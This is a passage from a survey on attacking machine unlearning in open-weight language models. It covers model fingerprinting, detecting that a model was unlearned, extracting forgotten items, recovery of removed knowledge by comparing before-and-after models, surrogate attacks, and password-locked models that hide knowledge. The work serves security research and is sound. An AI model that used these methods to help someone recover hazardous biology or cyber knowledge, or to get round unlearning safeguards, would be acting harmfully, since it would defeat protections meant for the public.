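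TensorGuard put 47 of the 50 derived models (94%) in the right group. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy fine-tuning caused the three errors. Accuracy fell to 54% when the program started from random points instead of the eight base models.

In one of the errors, the program assigned a model derived from Google's Gemma to Meta's Llama family. An investigator could probably have avoided this by checking the tensor shapes. Wu and colleagues point out that a matrix with the same name has 4,096 columns in a Llama model and 2,304 in a Gemma model. But shapes don't always distinguish model families. Based on the dimensions in its configuration file, Qwen3-8B's corresponding matrix is 1,024 × 4,096, the same as the Llama model's. Fingerprints are most useful for telling apart models whose architectures are the same or nearly the same.

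### Recognizing a model from its responses

Someone who can only send prompts to a hosted service has much less information about a model. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared methods that use a model's internals with methods that use only its responses. They tested both on the same 149 models and model configurations, including fine-tuned, merged and distilled models (distillation trains one model to imitate another). They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a related pair of models looks more similar than an unrelated pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. A method with access to the internals scored 0.896, while the best method that used only responses scored 0.720. At a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, the first method detected 63% of related pairs and the second detected 37%.

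Shao and colleagues explain the gap using a single artificial neuron with the output

$$Y = f(WX + K),$$

where *X* is the input, *W* is the weight, *K* is a constant and *f* is the activation function. An observer who sees only *Y* sees the effect of *W* after *f* has distorted it. The slope of the output,

$$\frac{dY}{dX} = W f'(WX + K),$$

has *W* as a direct factor, so it reveals more about the weight. For normally distributed inputs, and to a first-order approximation, they prove that the slope carries more than four times as much Fisher information about *W* (a measure of how precisely an observer could estimate it).

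Their method, ZeroPrint, estimates such slopes for a whole model by replacing words in a prompt with similar ones and measuring how much the response changes. Its score of 0.720 compares with 0.712 for the previous best method, so the theoretical advantage for one neuron brought very little improvement for a complete language model.

Looking for mistakes that a model inherits from its source has worked much better. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) select 40 multiple-choice questions that the source model answers confidently but wrongly, giving the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options. They also require that an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake. They then put each question to the suspect model with the four options in four different orders, and count how many of the 160 answers match the source's. In one demonstration, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B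 agreed with the original on 39 of the 40 questions. The separately trained Qwen3-1.7B agreed on 10, the number expected from random guessing.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, including fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled ones. It had an AUC of 0.967 and detected 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated ones. Four earlier methods scored between 0.52 and 0.67 on the same pairs. Much of that difference came from prompt format, because the tests often gave the source model plain text and the suspect model chat messages. When both received plain text, one of the earlier methods reached 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965. Tests with mixed formats are closer to what an outsider can do with a hosted service, which normally accepts only chat messages.

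Results also vary widely between test sets. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, tested about 700 fine-tuned or quantized versions of five base models. Their method, LLMPrint, uses prompts for which the base model gives two particular words nearly equal probability, and checks whether the suspect model favors the same word. Using responses alone, it detected between 81% and 98% of derived models, depending on the base model and the type of change, and wrongly matched at most 1.5% of unrelated ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the same method scored an AUC of 0.516, barely better than guessing. A single accuracy figure therefore can't show how well an outsider would do against a real service.

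LLMPrint does slightly better when the API returns each token's probability. Hu and colleagues call this "gray-box" access, which is another meaning of the term.

### How modification and concealment affect identification

Ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves enough of the fingerprint to identify the source, but heavy modification can erase it. The fine-tuned models that LLMPrint missed tended to have lost a lot of general ability. The missed versions of the base model Mistral-7B scored about 20% worse on standard tests. A company selling a service would have little reason to damage its model that badly to disguise it.

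Merging causes a different problem, because a merged model has more than one source. A test that compares it with one candidate at a time may find several matches, all of which could be correct.

Hosted services often hide a model behind a system prompt, the instructions a company adds to every conversation. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) tried to identify 12 models under 18 system prompts, such as those for a shopping assistant or a medical chatbot. They sent each service questions suited to its purpose, gave parts of the answers to known models, and compared how those models continued the text. The method identified the right model from 27 candidates in 80.6% of cases, compared with 48.1% for ZeroPrint, and ranked it in the top three in 90.3%.

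Li and colleagues also tested the method on two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each under six sampling settings, and it identified the correct source in 8 of the 12 trials. Two models are weak evidence about fine-tuned models in general, but the result suggests that a modified model is harder to recognize than one a company uses unchanged.

These tests are easier than a real investigation in other ways. In practice, the hidden model may not be among the candidates. AdaptPrint can return no match when its top two candidates score almost equally, but making this rule stricter also rejects more correct identifications. Some services send different questions to different models, which mixes their fingerprints. Longer candidate lists also produce more false matches. With a false-match rate of 1%, a list of 100 unrelated models would produce about one.

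A provider might also try to evade identification. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but they acknowledge that someone who knew where their questions came from could alter the model's answers to them. Hu and colleagues did test it, by fine-tuning models to defeat LLMPrint. An evader who knew the exact fingerprint prompts could escape detection completely, but one who knew only the general method almost always failed.

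Zhang and colleagues' test set did not include unlearned models, but unlearning would probably leave most of a model's fingerprint intact. Stemma takes its questions from MMLU. On that benchmark, RMU mainly damaged Zephyr-7B's answers in subjects close to the unlearning target, so answers to questions on history or law should still reveal the model's family.

Identifying a model from its responses alone is less reliable than identifying it from its weights, but this matters less to an attacker than to a developer accusing a company of breaking a license. The developer needs strong evidence because a false accusation could do serious harm. An attacker who wants a similar model to practice on can start with the most likely candidate and move on to the next if it doesn't work. Li and colleagues estimate that identifying one service costs about four cents in query fees. A company that hosts an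 unlearned version of a well-known open-weight model should therefore assume that a determined attacker can identify its model family.

### What usually stays private

Users can run a model without its training data, earlier checkpoints or full training recipe, and developers usually keep all three private. Qwen3-8B's download page has none of them. The recipe includes choices such as which documents the developer removed, how it mixed the rest, and how large the training steps were at each stage. Configuration files and tensor shapes contain almost no information about these choices.

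Casper and colleagues report that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered out or how much computing power it used for filtering, which they say makes it difficult to work out why filtering removed dangerous knowledge from some models and failed in others. The AI Act requires a public summary of training data, but the summary need not list individual documents. An outsider who can calculate a model's exact number of parameters may therefore still be unable to find out which virology papers it was trained on.

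## How outsiders learn that a model was unlearned

Unlearning is part of a model's training history, so a developer can publish the weights without disclosing whether they applied it, which method they used or what knowledge they removed. If a developer used RMU to remove a model's knowledge of chess openings and released it without comment, a chess player would soon notice that the model lacked knowledge of openings. But the player might assume it had never learned them, and would have little reason to suspect RMU.

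Shankar and colleagues treat both the architecture and the use of a particular unlearning procedure as freely available information for every major open model family. The evidence that outsiders can learn about the unlearning procedure is much weaker than the evidence that they can learn the architecture.

### What developers announce

Some publishers fully disclose the unlearning in the model card. The Center for AI Safety's *Zephyr RMU* card describes an unlearned version of Zephyr-7B from the WMDP project. It names RMU as the method and hazardous knowledge about biosecurity and cybersecurity as the target, and links to the original model.

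Outsiders can sometimes tell from a model's name that it was unlearned. The name of shirasko's *gemma-2-2b-it-rmu-uranium*, on Hugging Face, combines the base model (Google's Gemma 2 2B), the unlearning method (RMU) and the removed concept (uranium). The model belongs to a collection of 67 unlearned checkpoints that the publisher made from two base models using four methods.

Publishers can also disclose unlearning without describing it. The Hugging Face page for *Reva*, a model from the OPTML Group at Michigan State University, lists Zephyr-7B as the base model and a training dataset whose name indicates that it is biology text for a model to forget. The model card is empty, and there is no hint of unlearning in the model's name.

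In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested more than a dozen unlearned checkpoints and listed the method and base model for each. They thought it realistic that attackers would know what knowledge the publisher meant to remove.

All of these are research models, and their publishers had good reason to label the unlearning because they wanted other people to study it. A company that releases a model for general use has less reason to label it, and might leave it undescribed, like many other training steps. The company might mention unlearning in a safety framework, a document that explains how it manages dangerous capabilities, but a general statement that it uses unlearning would not reveal which models had undergone it.

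The research checkpoints therefore don't show that this information is public for every major model family. If a model card doesn't mention unlearning, the developer may not have used it, or may have used it without disclosing it.

### Detecting unlearning from a model's responses

An outsider who finds no announcement can examine the model itself. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to judge whether a response came from an original model or from its unlearned version. Some classifiers used only the text, and others used pre-logit activations, the numbers a model computes just before it scores the possible next tokens. Anyone with the weights can record these activations, but an ordinary API does not return them.

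Chen and colleagues tested models unlearned with RMU or NPO, using WMDP questions as prompts related to the forgotten knowledge and MMLU questions as unrelated prompts. Unlearning is easy to detect with related prompts, because the unlearned model often gives gibberish where the original gives sensible answers. With unrelated prompts, both models may give correct and fluent answers, but the researchers report that detection can still exceed 90% accuracy.

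Text alone gives much less consistent results. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, a web page that collects results from the paper, lists these accuracies for classifiers that saw only the models' answers to MMLU questions:

| Model | Accuracy in detecting RMU from text |
|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.9% |
| Yi-34B | 95.8% |

The result for Zephyr-7B is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. PaperNotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, an online summary of the research, gives matching figures for three of the four models. According to the summary, RMU could generally be detected from activations with above 90% accuracy on unrelated prompts. NPO was much easier to detect, with 99% to 100% accuracy from Zephyr-7B's text alone. PaperNotes attributes this to NPO's broader damage to a model's answers.

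Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. Yi-34B fits that pattern, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly lower than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The four models also come from different families, so training differences might explain some of the variation.

These figures are for single responses. An outsider could combine many, so a weak result on single responses doesn't guarantee that unlearning will go undetected. Suppose a classifier labels 54% of an unlearned model's responses as unlearned, and 46% of the original model's. Over 1,000 responses from each, it would apply that label about 540 times to the unlearned model and 460 times to the original, while chance would typically shift each count by only about 16. Combining responses would work only if the 54% reflected a real difference and the classifier's errors on different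 prompts were mostly independent.

The outsider also needs examples to train the classifier. PaperNotes reports that accuracy depended heavily on the mix of prompts. A classifier trained on Llama's answers to both WMDP and MMLU questions had the 78.9% accuracy shown above. Training it only on answers to WMDP questions lowered its accuracy on MMLU questions to 51.8%.

Someone investigating an unfamiliar release may have no labeled examples from that model, so they would have to train the classifier on other models. In a poster, Chen and colleagues report that classifiers using activations to detect RMU generalized well across models. In PaperNotes' account, however, classifiers trained on the Llama model transferred poorly to the others.

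To see where the traces were, Chen and colleagues looked for the directions in which a model's activations vary most. Let each row of a matrix *H* hold the activations for one response, after subtracting the average of each column. Singular value decomposition writes this matrix as

$$H = U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}.$$

The first column of *V*, *v*₁, is the direction of greatest variation, and *Hv*₁ gives each response's position along it. In Yi-34B, unlearning shifted these positions even for unrelated prompts. The shift was visible in the last layer with NPO, but with RMU it appeared in layer 13 and not in the last layer. RMU alters only a few layers, so a trace in the middle of the network is unsurprising. An outsider with the weights could use differences like this to help guess the unlearning method.

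### Telling unlearning apart from other changes

Chen and colleagues' poster compares only original models with unlearned ones. The comparisons show that unlearning changes a model in ways a classifier can detect, but other kinds of training change models too. Fine-tuning a model on recipes might alter its writing style and activations enough for the same classifier to label it as unlearned. To rule this out, researchers would need to include ordinary fine-tuned models and measure how often the classifier mislabels them.

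A detector's false positive rate matters because ordinary fine-tuned models are probably far more common than unlearned ones. If 10 of 1,000 models were unlearned, a detector that flags 90% of unlearned models and 10% of ordinary ones would flag 9 unlearned models and 99 ordinary ones. Only about 8% of the models it flagged would be unlearned.

*Seamless Deception* (2026) raises a related objection, that unlearning may be easy to detect mainly because it makes a model less fluent. It also questions whether the classifiers would work on new subjects or architectures. Chen and colleagues' transfer results partly address the concern about architectures, but they tested only WMDP topics.

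*Seamless Deception* used password-locked models, which conceal some of their knowledge unless the prompt contains a password. Classifiers identified some of these models even when the locking had not harmed their fluency or performance, and also worked on models and subjects they had not been trained on. Concealed knowledge may therefore leave a trace that is separate from general damage. The study found that larger models concealed knowledge better, but Chen and colleagues found larger unlearned models easier to detect, so neither result is a safe general rule about size.

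A model may also lack knowledge because its developer filtered the training data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did badly on dual-use biology without any unlearning. In *MALTO at SVELA*, Munis, Sabato and colleagues designed a classifier that uses attention patterns and other internal signals to sort items into those a model retained, those it forgot and those it never saw. If such a classifier worked reliably on released models, an attacker could use it to learn whether there had ever been any knowledge to recover.

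### Working out what a model has forgotten

Outsiders can often easily find the general subject that a developer removed. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored about as well as guessing on ordinary virology questions but kept most of its ability elsewhere, so a person could find the gap by testing it on a range of subjects. According to *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, an attacker who knows what kind of data a classifier was trained on can likewise find the forgotten category by systematically testing the classifier.

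Identifying the individual facts in a forget set is harder. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) studied 258 unlearned models and identified forgotten items with up to 99% accuracy. An earlier version of the paper, *FUMA* (Mou, Deepak and colleagues), describes the experiments in detail. The researchers usually made Llama-2-7B forget one question and its answer, about either an invented author or a real public figure. They then gave the attacker five questions and asked which one the model had forgotten.

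Accuracy depended greatly on the attacker's access. These results are for questions drawn from many topics:

| Attacker's access | Evidence used | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random guess | 20% |
| Text responses | GPT-4's judgment of the answers | 22.5% |
| Token probabilities | How improbable the model rated the text | 20% to 23% |
| Token probabilities from the original and unlearned models | Change in those ratings | 49% |
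| Weights | Size of the gradient | 41% |
| Weights, with the unlearning changes in a separate adapter | Gradient in the adapter compared with the rest of the model | 99% |

The attack in the last row was still 98% accurate when the researchers gave it 1,000 possible questions instead of five. In another test, they gave the attacker a set of 2,878 questions about public figures, without a shortlist. The attack first narrowed the search to a few people and then identified the forgotten question for 27 of 30 models.

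Mou and colleagues suggest why gradients reveal unlearning better than probabilities do. A low probability doesn't show that the model used to know the answer, because the question may just be hard. Unlearning lowers the probability of one answer but is meant to leave similar questions unaffected. This creates a sharp local bump in the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The gradient measures the slope of that bump, so it is larger for the forgotten question than for similar ones.

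The 99% figure depends on how the developer stores the changes. In these experiments, the changes were in an adapter separate from the original weights, but a developer can merge an adapter into the model before release, which would prevent an outsider from making the same comparison. The attack was 33% accurate when it used only gradients from outside the adapter. Changing the adapter's size made little difference, which Mou and colleagues take as a sign that the attack would also work after full fine-tuning, though they acknowledge they did not test this.

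Mou and colleagues' attack also assumes that unlearning took place. It ranks possible targets, so it would pick one even for a model that had only been fine-tuned to write recipes. They describe gradients as indicating recent updates to the model, but they do not compare unlearning with ordinary fine-tuning. Their abstract mentions four unlearning methods, but they say that all their experiments used one method, which combines gradient ascent with training on retained material.

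*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* reports much more success using only text responses. The researchers tested NPO and two other methods on three model families, using harmless benchmarks such as TOFU. Their attack identified the person or other entity that the model had forgotten in every main test. On average it recovered 86% to 95% of the forgotten questions, depending on the benchmark, but 32% to 42% of the questions it proposed were not in the forget set.

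The type of unlearning probably explains much of the difference. Mou and colleagues' models usually gave plausible wrong answers. The models in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* had learned to refuse questions about the forgotten material or say they didn't know, so the attacker could look for refusals. That attacker also had examples of questions the model still answered, and a list of between 24 and 223 candidates that included the forgotten entity. Few attackers would have such a list for a large web-based forget set.

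In one set of tests, models treated with NPO produced no words from the forgotten answers, according to a standard measure of overlap, but the attack still recovered 96% of the questions. A developer who checks only whether a model still reveals forgotten answers would miss this.

Access to the original model helps because an outsider can compare the two versions. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) calculates the change in loss for an item *x*,

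$$d(x) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearned}}(x) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}(x).$$

A value near zero means the model treats the item much as before. The researchers found stronger signs of forgetting for claims they had directly unlearned than for related claims.

For some models, an outsider can make the comparison without running either version. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) studies image generators that have unlearned a concept, such as an object or an artist's style. Its method compares the weights of the public original and the unlearned model, then searches a list of ordinary words for the missing concepts. It needs no information about the unlearning algorithm or which weights the publisher edited. The method may not carry over to language models because they are so different, but its results suggest that publishers shouldn't rely on keeping the unlearning algorithm secret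 when the original weights are public.

### Whether to keep unlearning secret

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned how it worked. Only the key, which users can easily change, should have to be secret. Security researchers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to many other systems. For unlearning, it implies that protection shouldn't depend on attackers being unaware that a model was unlearned or how it was done.

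Unlearning has no equivalent of an encryption key. An attacker who knows that a developer used one of ten published unlearning methods needs at most ten guesses to find the right one, while a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A key's owner can also replace it after a leak, but the developer can't change the unlearning method in copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

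Secrecy could still put off some attackers. An unskilled person who gets nonsense answers may decide that the model is bad at the subject and give up. Someone who knows that the model was unlearned has more reason to continue, and Chen and colleagues warn that identifying a model as unlearned creates a new risk that people will try to recover the unlearned knowledge. But secrecy may not delay a persistent attacker much. If one of five similar models was unlearned, an attacker who tries them in random order will find it after three attempts on average.

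A developer could also try to leave fewer traces. The formal definition of unlearning limits how well any detector can distinguish an unlearned model from one retrained without the forget set. If a detector flags a proportion *f* of retrained models, it can flag at most

$$e^{\varepsilon}f + \delta$$

of unlearned ones. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would catch at most 6.5% of unlearned models. RMU and NPO offer no such guarantee.

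*The Unseen Threat* (2026) examines whether slightly altered inputs can produce different responses from an unlearned model and a retrained one, even when the two meet a formal standard of indistinguishability. That standard concerns probabilities over many possible training runs, so it doesn't guarantee that two particular models will respond the same way to every input.

Even when unlearning is perfect, an outsider can also compare the model with any earlier release. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that uses the versions from before and after unlearning to extract removed data, even if the developer retrained the model from scratch. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) had earlier warned that unlearning could reveal more about the texts it was supposed to remove.

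The strongest objection to secrecy is that outside researchers can't properly evaluate unlearning if they don't know that a developer used it. Because publishers had labeled their checkpoints, Jang and colleagues could compare eight methods and show that one was much more vulnerable to changes in the prompt than the others. Without the labels, users might have relied on the weak method for longer. A developer could tell selected auditors in confidence, but other researchers would then have to trust the auditors' conclusions.

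More openness also creates risks. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that a difference large enough to prove deletion can also reveal what the developer deleted. This is a serious problem for personal data. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* gives the example of a medical assistant that has learned to suppress a link between a patient and HIV treatment. If it refuses only when someone asks about that patient and that treatment, the refusal reveals the link.

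A developer who removes virology knowledge risks less by announcing the subject, since anyone can find the gap by asking the model questions. The developer could publish the method and the broad subject but withhold the forget set. Outside researchers could then test the unlearning.

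## What earlier and related models give an attacker

Unlearning produces a second version of a model, but the original still contains everything the developer wanted to remove. If the original is still available to download, an attacker can use it instead. For example, an attacker can get the original Zephyr-7B by following a link on the model card for the Center for AI Safety's unlearned version.

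Knowing an open-weight model's family, and that its developer applied unlearning, may help an attacker mainly by making it possible to find the original model from before unlearning. Better unlearning would not protect against an attacker who uses the original, because even a perfect method would leave it unchanged.

Unlearning still has some use when the original model is public. A company that builds a chatbot on the unlearned version reduces the risk of giving customers dangerous answers, since customers can't change which model the company runs. But unlearning does not keep the knowledge from someone who downloads the original.

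### Why developers can't take a model back

The weights of an open-weight model are ordinary files, and those of a small model such as Qwen3-8B fit on a cheap memory stick. A copy runs without contacting the developer and keeps working indefinitely, even if the developer deletes the download page or changes the license.

Casper and colleagues write that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible, but there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they have. They add that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution in different countries. A developer who wanted to recall a model would also have to find its fine-tuned, quantized and merged versions, most of which would probably still contain the hazardous knowledge.

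The knowledge may also come from an earlier model. Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of the open-weight model Mistral-7B. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. An attacker without a copy of Zephyr-7B could therefore probably still get most of its biology knowledge from Mistral-7B.

### When another model will do

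An attacker does not need the original if another available model knows as much. Let *M* be the set of models an attacker can obtain, and let *K*(*m*) measure how much model *m* knows about the subject. The best the attacker can do by choosing among them is

$$K_{\text{best}} = \max_{m \in M} K(m).$$

Unlearning one model lowers the attacker's best score only if that model scored higher than every other available model, and then only to the score of the next best. Suppose the original Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B had both stayed private. An attacker could still have used Llama 2 7B, a Meta model of similar size. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* reports that it scored 48.9% on biology questions before unlearning. Unlearning Zephyr-7B would then have lowered the attacker's best score from about 64% to about 49%, rather than to the unlearned model's 31%.

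Unlearning therefore denies knowledge to attackers only if they can't get a comparable model that contains it. They are most likely to lack one when the unlearned model is well ahead of everything else available, provided the developer removes the knowledge before the first release.

An earlier or related model helps an attacker only if its capabilities are comparable, as a recent release illustrates. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training before publishing the weights. This is data removal rather than unlearning, but the same reasoning applies. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous open-weight model, Kimi K3, scored only 33%, so an attacker would gain nothing by going back to it. A version of K3.1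 Pro that scored 90.5% would help, but Moonshot released weights only after the removal.

Older public models become less useful to attackers as more capable ones are released. A developer who starts removing hazardous knowledge now can't undo earlier releases, but may still limit what attackers can get from later models.

### Threat models that leave out the original

Researchers often assume that the attacker does not have the original model from before unlearning. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* assumes an attacker who knows the architecture family and can download the unlearned weights, but who has neither the original model nor any checkpoints from partway through unlearning.

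That fits a developer who unlearns before the first release, but not the two models in the paper's biology tests, because anyone can download their originals. The paper's unlearning method lowered accuracy on biology questions from 48.9% to 25.1% for Llama 2 7B, and from 55.2% to 32.3% for Mistral's Ministral-8B.

The experiments are still informative as simulations of a developer who applies unlearning to a model before releasing it. Academic researchers have to simulate this case because they rarely have access to a company's unreleased models. The results show how well the unlearned weights resist attack, but not that unlearning Llama 2 7B today would keep biology knowledge from anyone.

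*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* and *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* also assume that the attacker lacks the original model, but they consider hosted models, where this assumption is more reasonable. A customer may still have saved the original model's answers, and sometimes the token probabilities returned with them.

### Comparing a model before and after unlearning

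An attacker who has both the original model and the unlearned one can sometimes learn more about the removed text than the original alone would reveal. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, an earlier version of *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this for exact unlearning, in which the developer retrains the model without the forget set.

Retraining a language model from scratch would have cost too much, so they applied the idea to fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama 2 7B and Microsoft's smaller Phi-1.5, on a dataset to produce the "before" models. For each "after" model, they fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the same dataset with 10% left out.

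The experiments used BBC news articles from the MUSE benchmark, the invented authors from TOFU, and biology papers from WMDP. The simulated attacker had the first half of each removed sentence, or the question for TOFU, and tried to produce the rest. The table gives the share of items whose missing text the attacker recovered exactly.

| Dataset | Model | "After" model only | "Before" model only | Both models |
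|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Having both the earlier and later models helped in all six tests, by 2.5 to 12.3 percentage points. Exact recovery almost tripled for Phi-1.5 on the biology papers. The comparison added fairly little for Llama 2 7B on news articles because the earlier model had already memorized so much.

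To see why the difference between two models carries information, suppose a dataset about lighthouses contained the sentence "The keeper's cat was called Biscuit", and the developer removed it. As the next word after "called", the "before" model might give "Tom" a probability of 30%, because it is a common name for a cat, and "Biscuit" 20%. The "after" model might still give "Tom" 30% but "Biscuit" only 1%. Someone with only the "before" model would guess "Tom". Someone with both could calculate how much each probability had changed:

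$$\log\frac{0.30}{0.30} = 0 \quad\text{for Tom}, \qquad \log\frac{0.20}{0.01} \approx 3.0 \quad\text{for Biscuit}.$$

Both models were trained on the same pretraining text and the same 90% of the dataset, so the effects of that material largely cancel out. Most of the remaining difference comes from the text that only one model was trained on.

This also explains why the comparison worked less well with approximate unlearning methods, which adjust the finished model instead of retraining it. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, the "before" model alone recovered 7.0% of the answers. Having both models raised this to 12.0% after exact unlearning but only 8.0% after NPO. Wu and colleagues found that the gain shrank as the unlearned model lost general usefulness. NPO had also changed much that was unrelated to the forget set, which obscured the relevant changes. An attacker who has the original may therefore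 learn more from a comparison when the developer has done the unlearning well.

Wu and colleagues tried two defenses. Adding unrelated text when training the "after" model reduced recovery only slightly, even with ten times as much unrelated text as removed text. Adding random noise during training worked better, but enough noise to cancel most of the attacker's gain also ruined much of what the model was supposed to keep. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) found that access to both models also allowed better reconstruction of removed images than access to the earlier model alone.

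Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on synthetic medical records, then used unlearning to remove some of them. An attacker who knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth recovered 14% of the removed records exactly with the model from before unlearning, and 21% with the models from both before and after. These results are a serious warning about privacy because the exact contents of a single record matter to the patient.

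The results provide much less evidence about hazardous knowledge. The biology papers came from the part of WMDP that unlearned models are supposed to retain, so the experiment did not involve hazardous text. The attacker also started with half of every sentence, and completing a memorized sentence does not show that a model can answer questions about it or apply it to a practical problem. The models had also learned the text in a few rounds of fine-tuning, whereas a model usually learns virology from many documents during pretraining.

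For hazardous knowledge, access to the original model matters far more than comparing it with the unlearned one. An attacker who has the original can ask it about the subject, and the exact wording of the removed documents would add little.

### Related models as surrogates

An attacker who can't get the original model may still get a close relative, such as a larger or smaller model from the same family. The relative may contain the removed knowledge. If a developer releases a family in three sizes and unlearns only the middle one, an attacker can use the largest. If the relative lacks the knowledge, the attacker could still study it as a surrogate for the model they can't inspect.

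Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, tested a surrogate attack on a model whose provider accepts requests to unlearn particular entities, such as people or brands. The attacker wants the model to lose knowledge that nobody has asked the provider to remove. The attack tests whether someone can use a related model to predict how unlearning will spread inside a model they can only query. It is not evidence that a surrogate helps people recover hazardous knowledge, because it only damages knowledge.

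The attack exploits superposition. A language model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the representations of different concepts overlap. Unlearning one concept can therefore damage another that seems unrelated. In one example, a model that had unlearned other entities described Australia as a science fiction film. An attacker who knows which concepts overlap can submit removal requests that look harmless but damage the intended target.

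Li and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-7B, using Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-14B as surrogates. Another language model scored the target model's answers from 0 to 1 for factual accuracy. Before the attack, the average scores on the three subjects were between 0.84 and 0.93. The table shows how far the scores fell, averaged over two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and NPO.

| How the attacker chose the requests | General facts | Medical terms | Social groups |
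|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| With the 3B surrogate | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| With the 14B surrogate | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| With the target's own weights | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The 14B surrogate was nearly as useful as the target's own weights, and slightly more useful in two of the six tests. The 3B surrogate was much less reliable. In its weakest result, with NPO on medical terms, it lowered the score by 0.090, barely more than the 0.085 for random requests. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even a weak surrogate is enough for the attack to work.

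Li and colleagues suggest that the predictions carry over because models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps. They did not test a surrogate from a different family, so it is unclear how much the shared family helped. A Llama model of similar quality might have worked just as well, in which case knowing the target's family would have helped this attacker very little.

### How much related models have in common

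Two models can have the same architecture and still be organized differently inside. In simplified form, part of each layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*₁, applies a function *f* to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix *W*₂. If a matrix *P* shuffles the order of the numbers in the middle, then

$$(W_2P^{\mathsf T})\,f(PW_1x) = W_2\,f(W_1x).$$

The shuffled network gives exactly the same outputs as the original, but its weights are in different places. If two models were trained separately, there is no reason for the 500th number in the middle of a layer to mean the same thing in both, and the models may have learned different features altogether.

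Li and colleagues' method avoids the ordering problem because it compares concepts with each other inside a single model, and whether two concepts overlap does not depend on the order in which the model stores its numbers. This helps explain how the method could work between models of different widths. An attack that relied on a feature's exact position would be much less likely to carry over.

Differences in training data matter too. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models had the same architecture but very different knowledge of dual-use biology. Post-training, the training that turns a pretrained model into a finished product, can also change a model substantially. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a model that has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, yet the two models' hacking scores were 81% and 33%. An attacker who used Kimi K3 to estimate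 its successor's abilities would have been badly wrong.

A model's closest relatives are usually those fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. They start with identical weights, so their internal features are likely to stay in much the same places unless the fine-tuning is heavy. Models of different sizes within a family normally come from separate training runs and have less in common. If a company hosts a fine-tuned version of a public checkpoint, an attacker can therefore download a much better surrogate than if the company had trained the same architecture from scratch.

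## What changes when the weights can be modified

Someone who knows only a model's design can plan an attack on its weights but can't carry it out. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can train the model further, change individual weights, alter its activations while it runs, and leave out any filter the developer supplied. They can also test the model as much as they like, because nobody monitors a copy on a private computer. A company that hosts a model can close the account of a customer who sends thousands of suspicious questions. If an experiment ruins the copy, the attacker can start again from the downloaded files.

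The attacker usually still lacks the forget set, even after working out its subject. But experiments since 2024 suggest that attackers seldom need it to bring the knowledge back, so keeping it secret would probably do little to protect the model.

### Experiments from 2024 and 2025

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) gave their simulated attacker the weights of the unlearned model, along with the original model or an equivalent. They attacked versions of Zephyr-7B treated with RMU and NPO and, for comparison, a version they had trained to refuse questions on the same subjects. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

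| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
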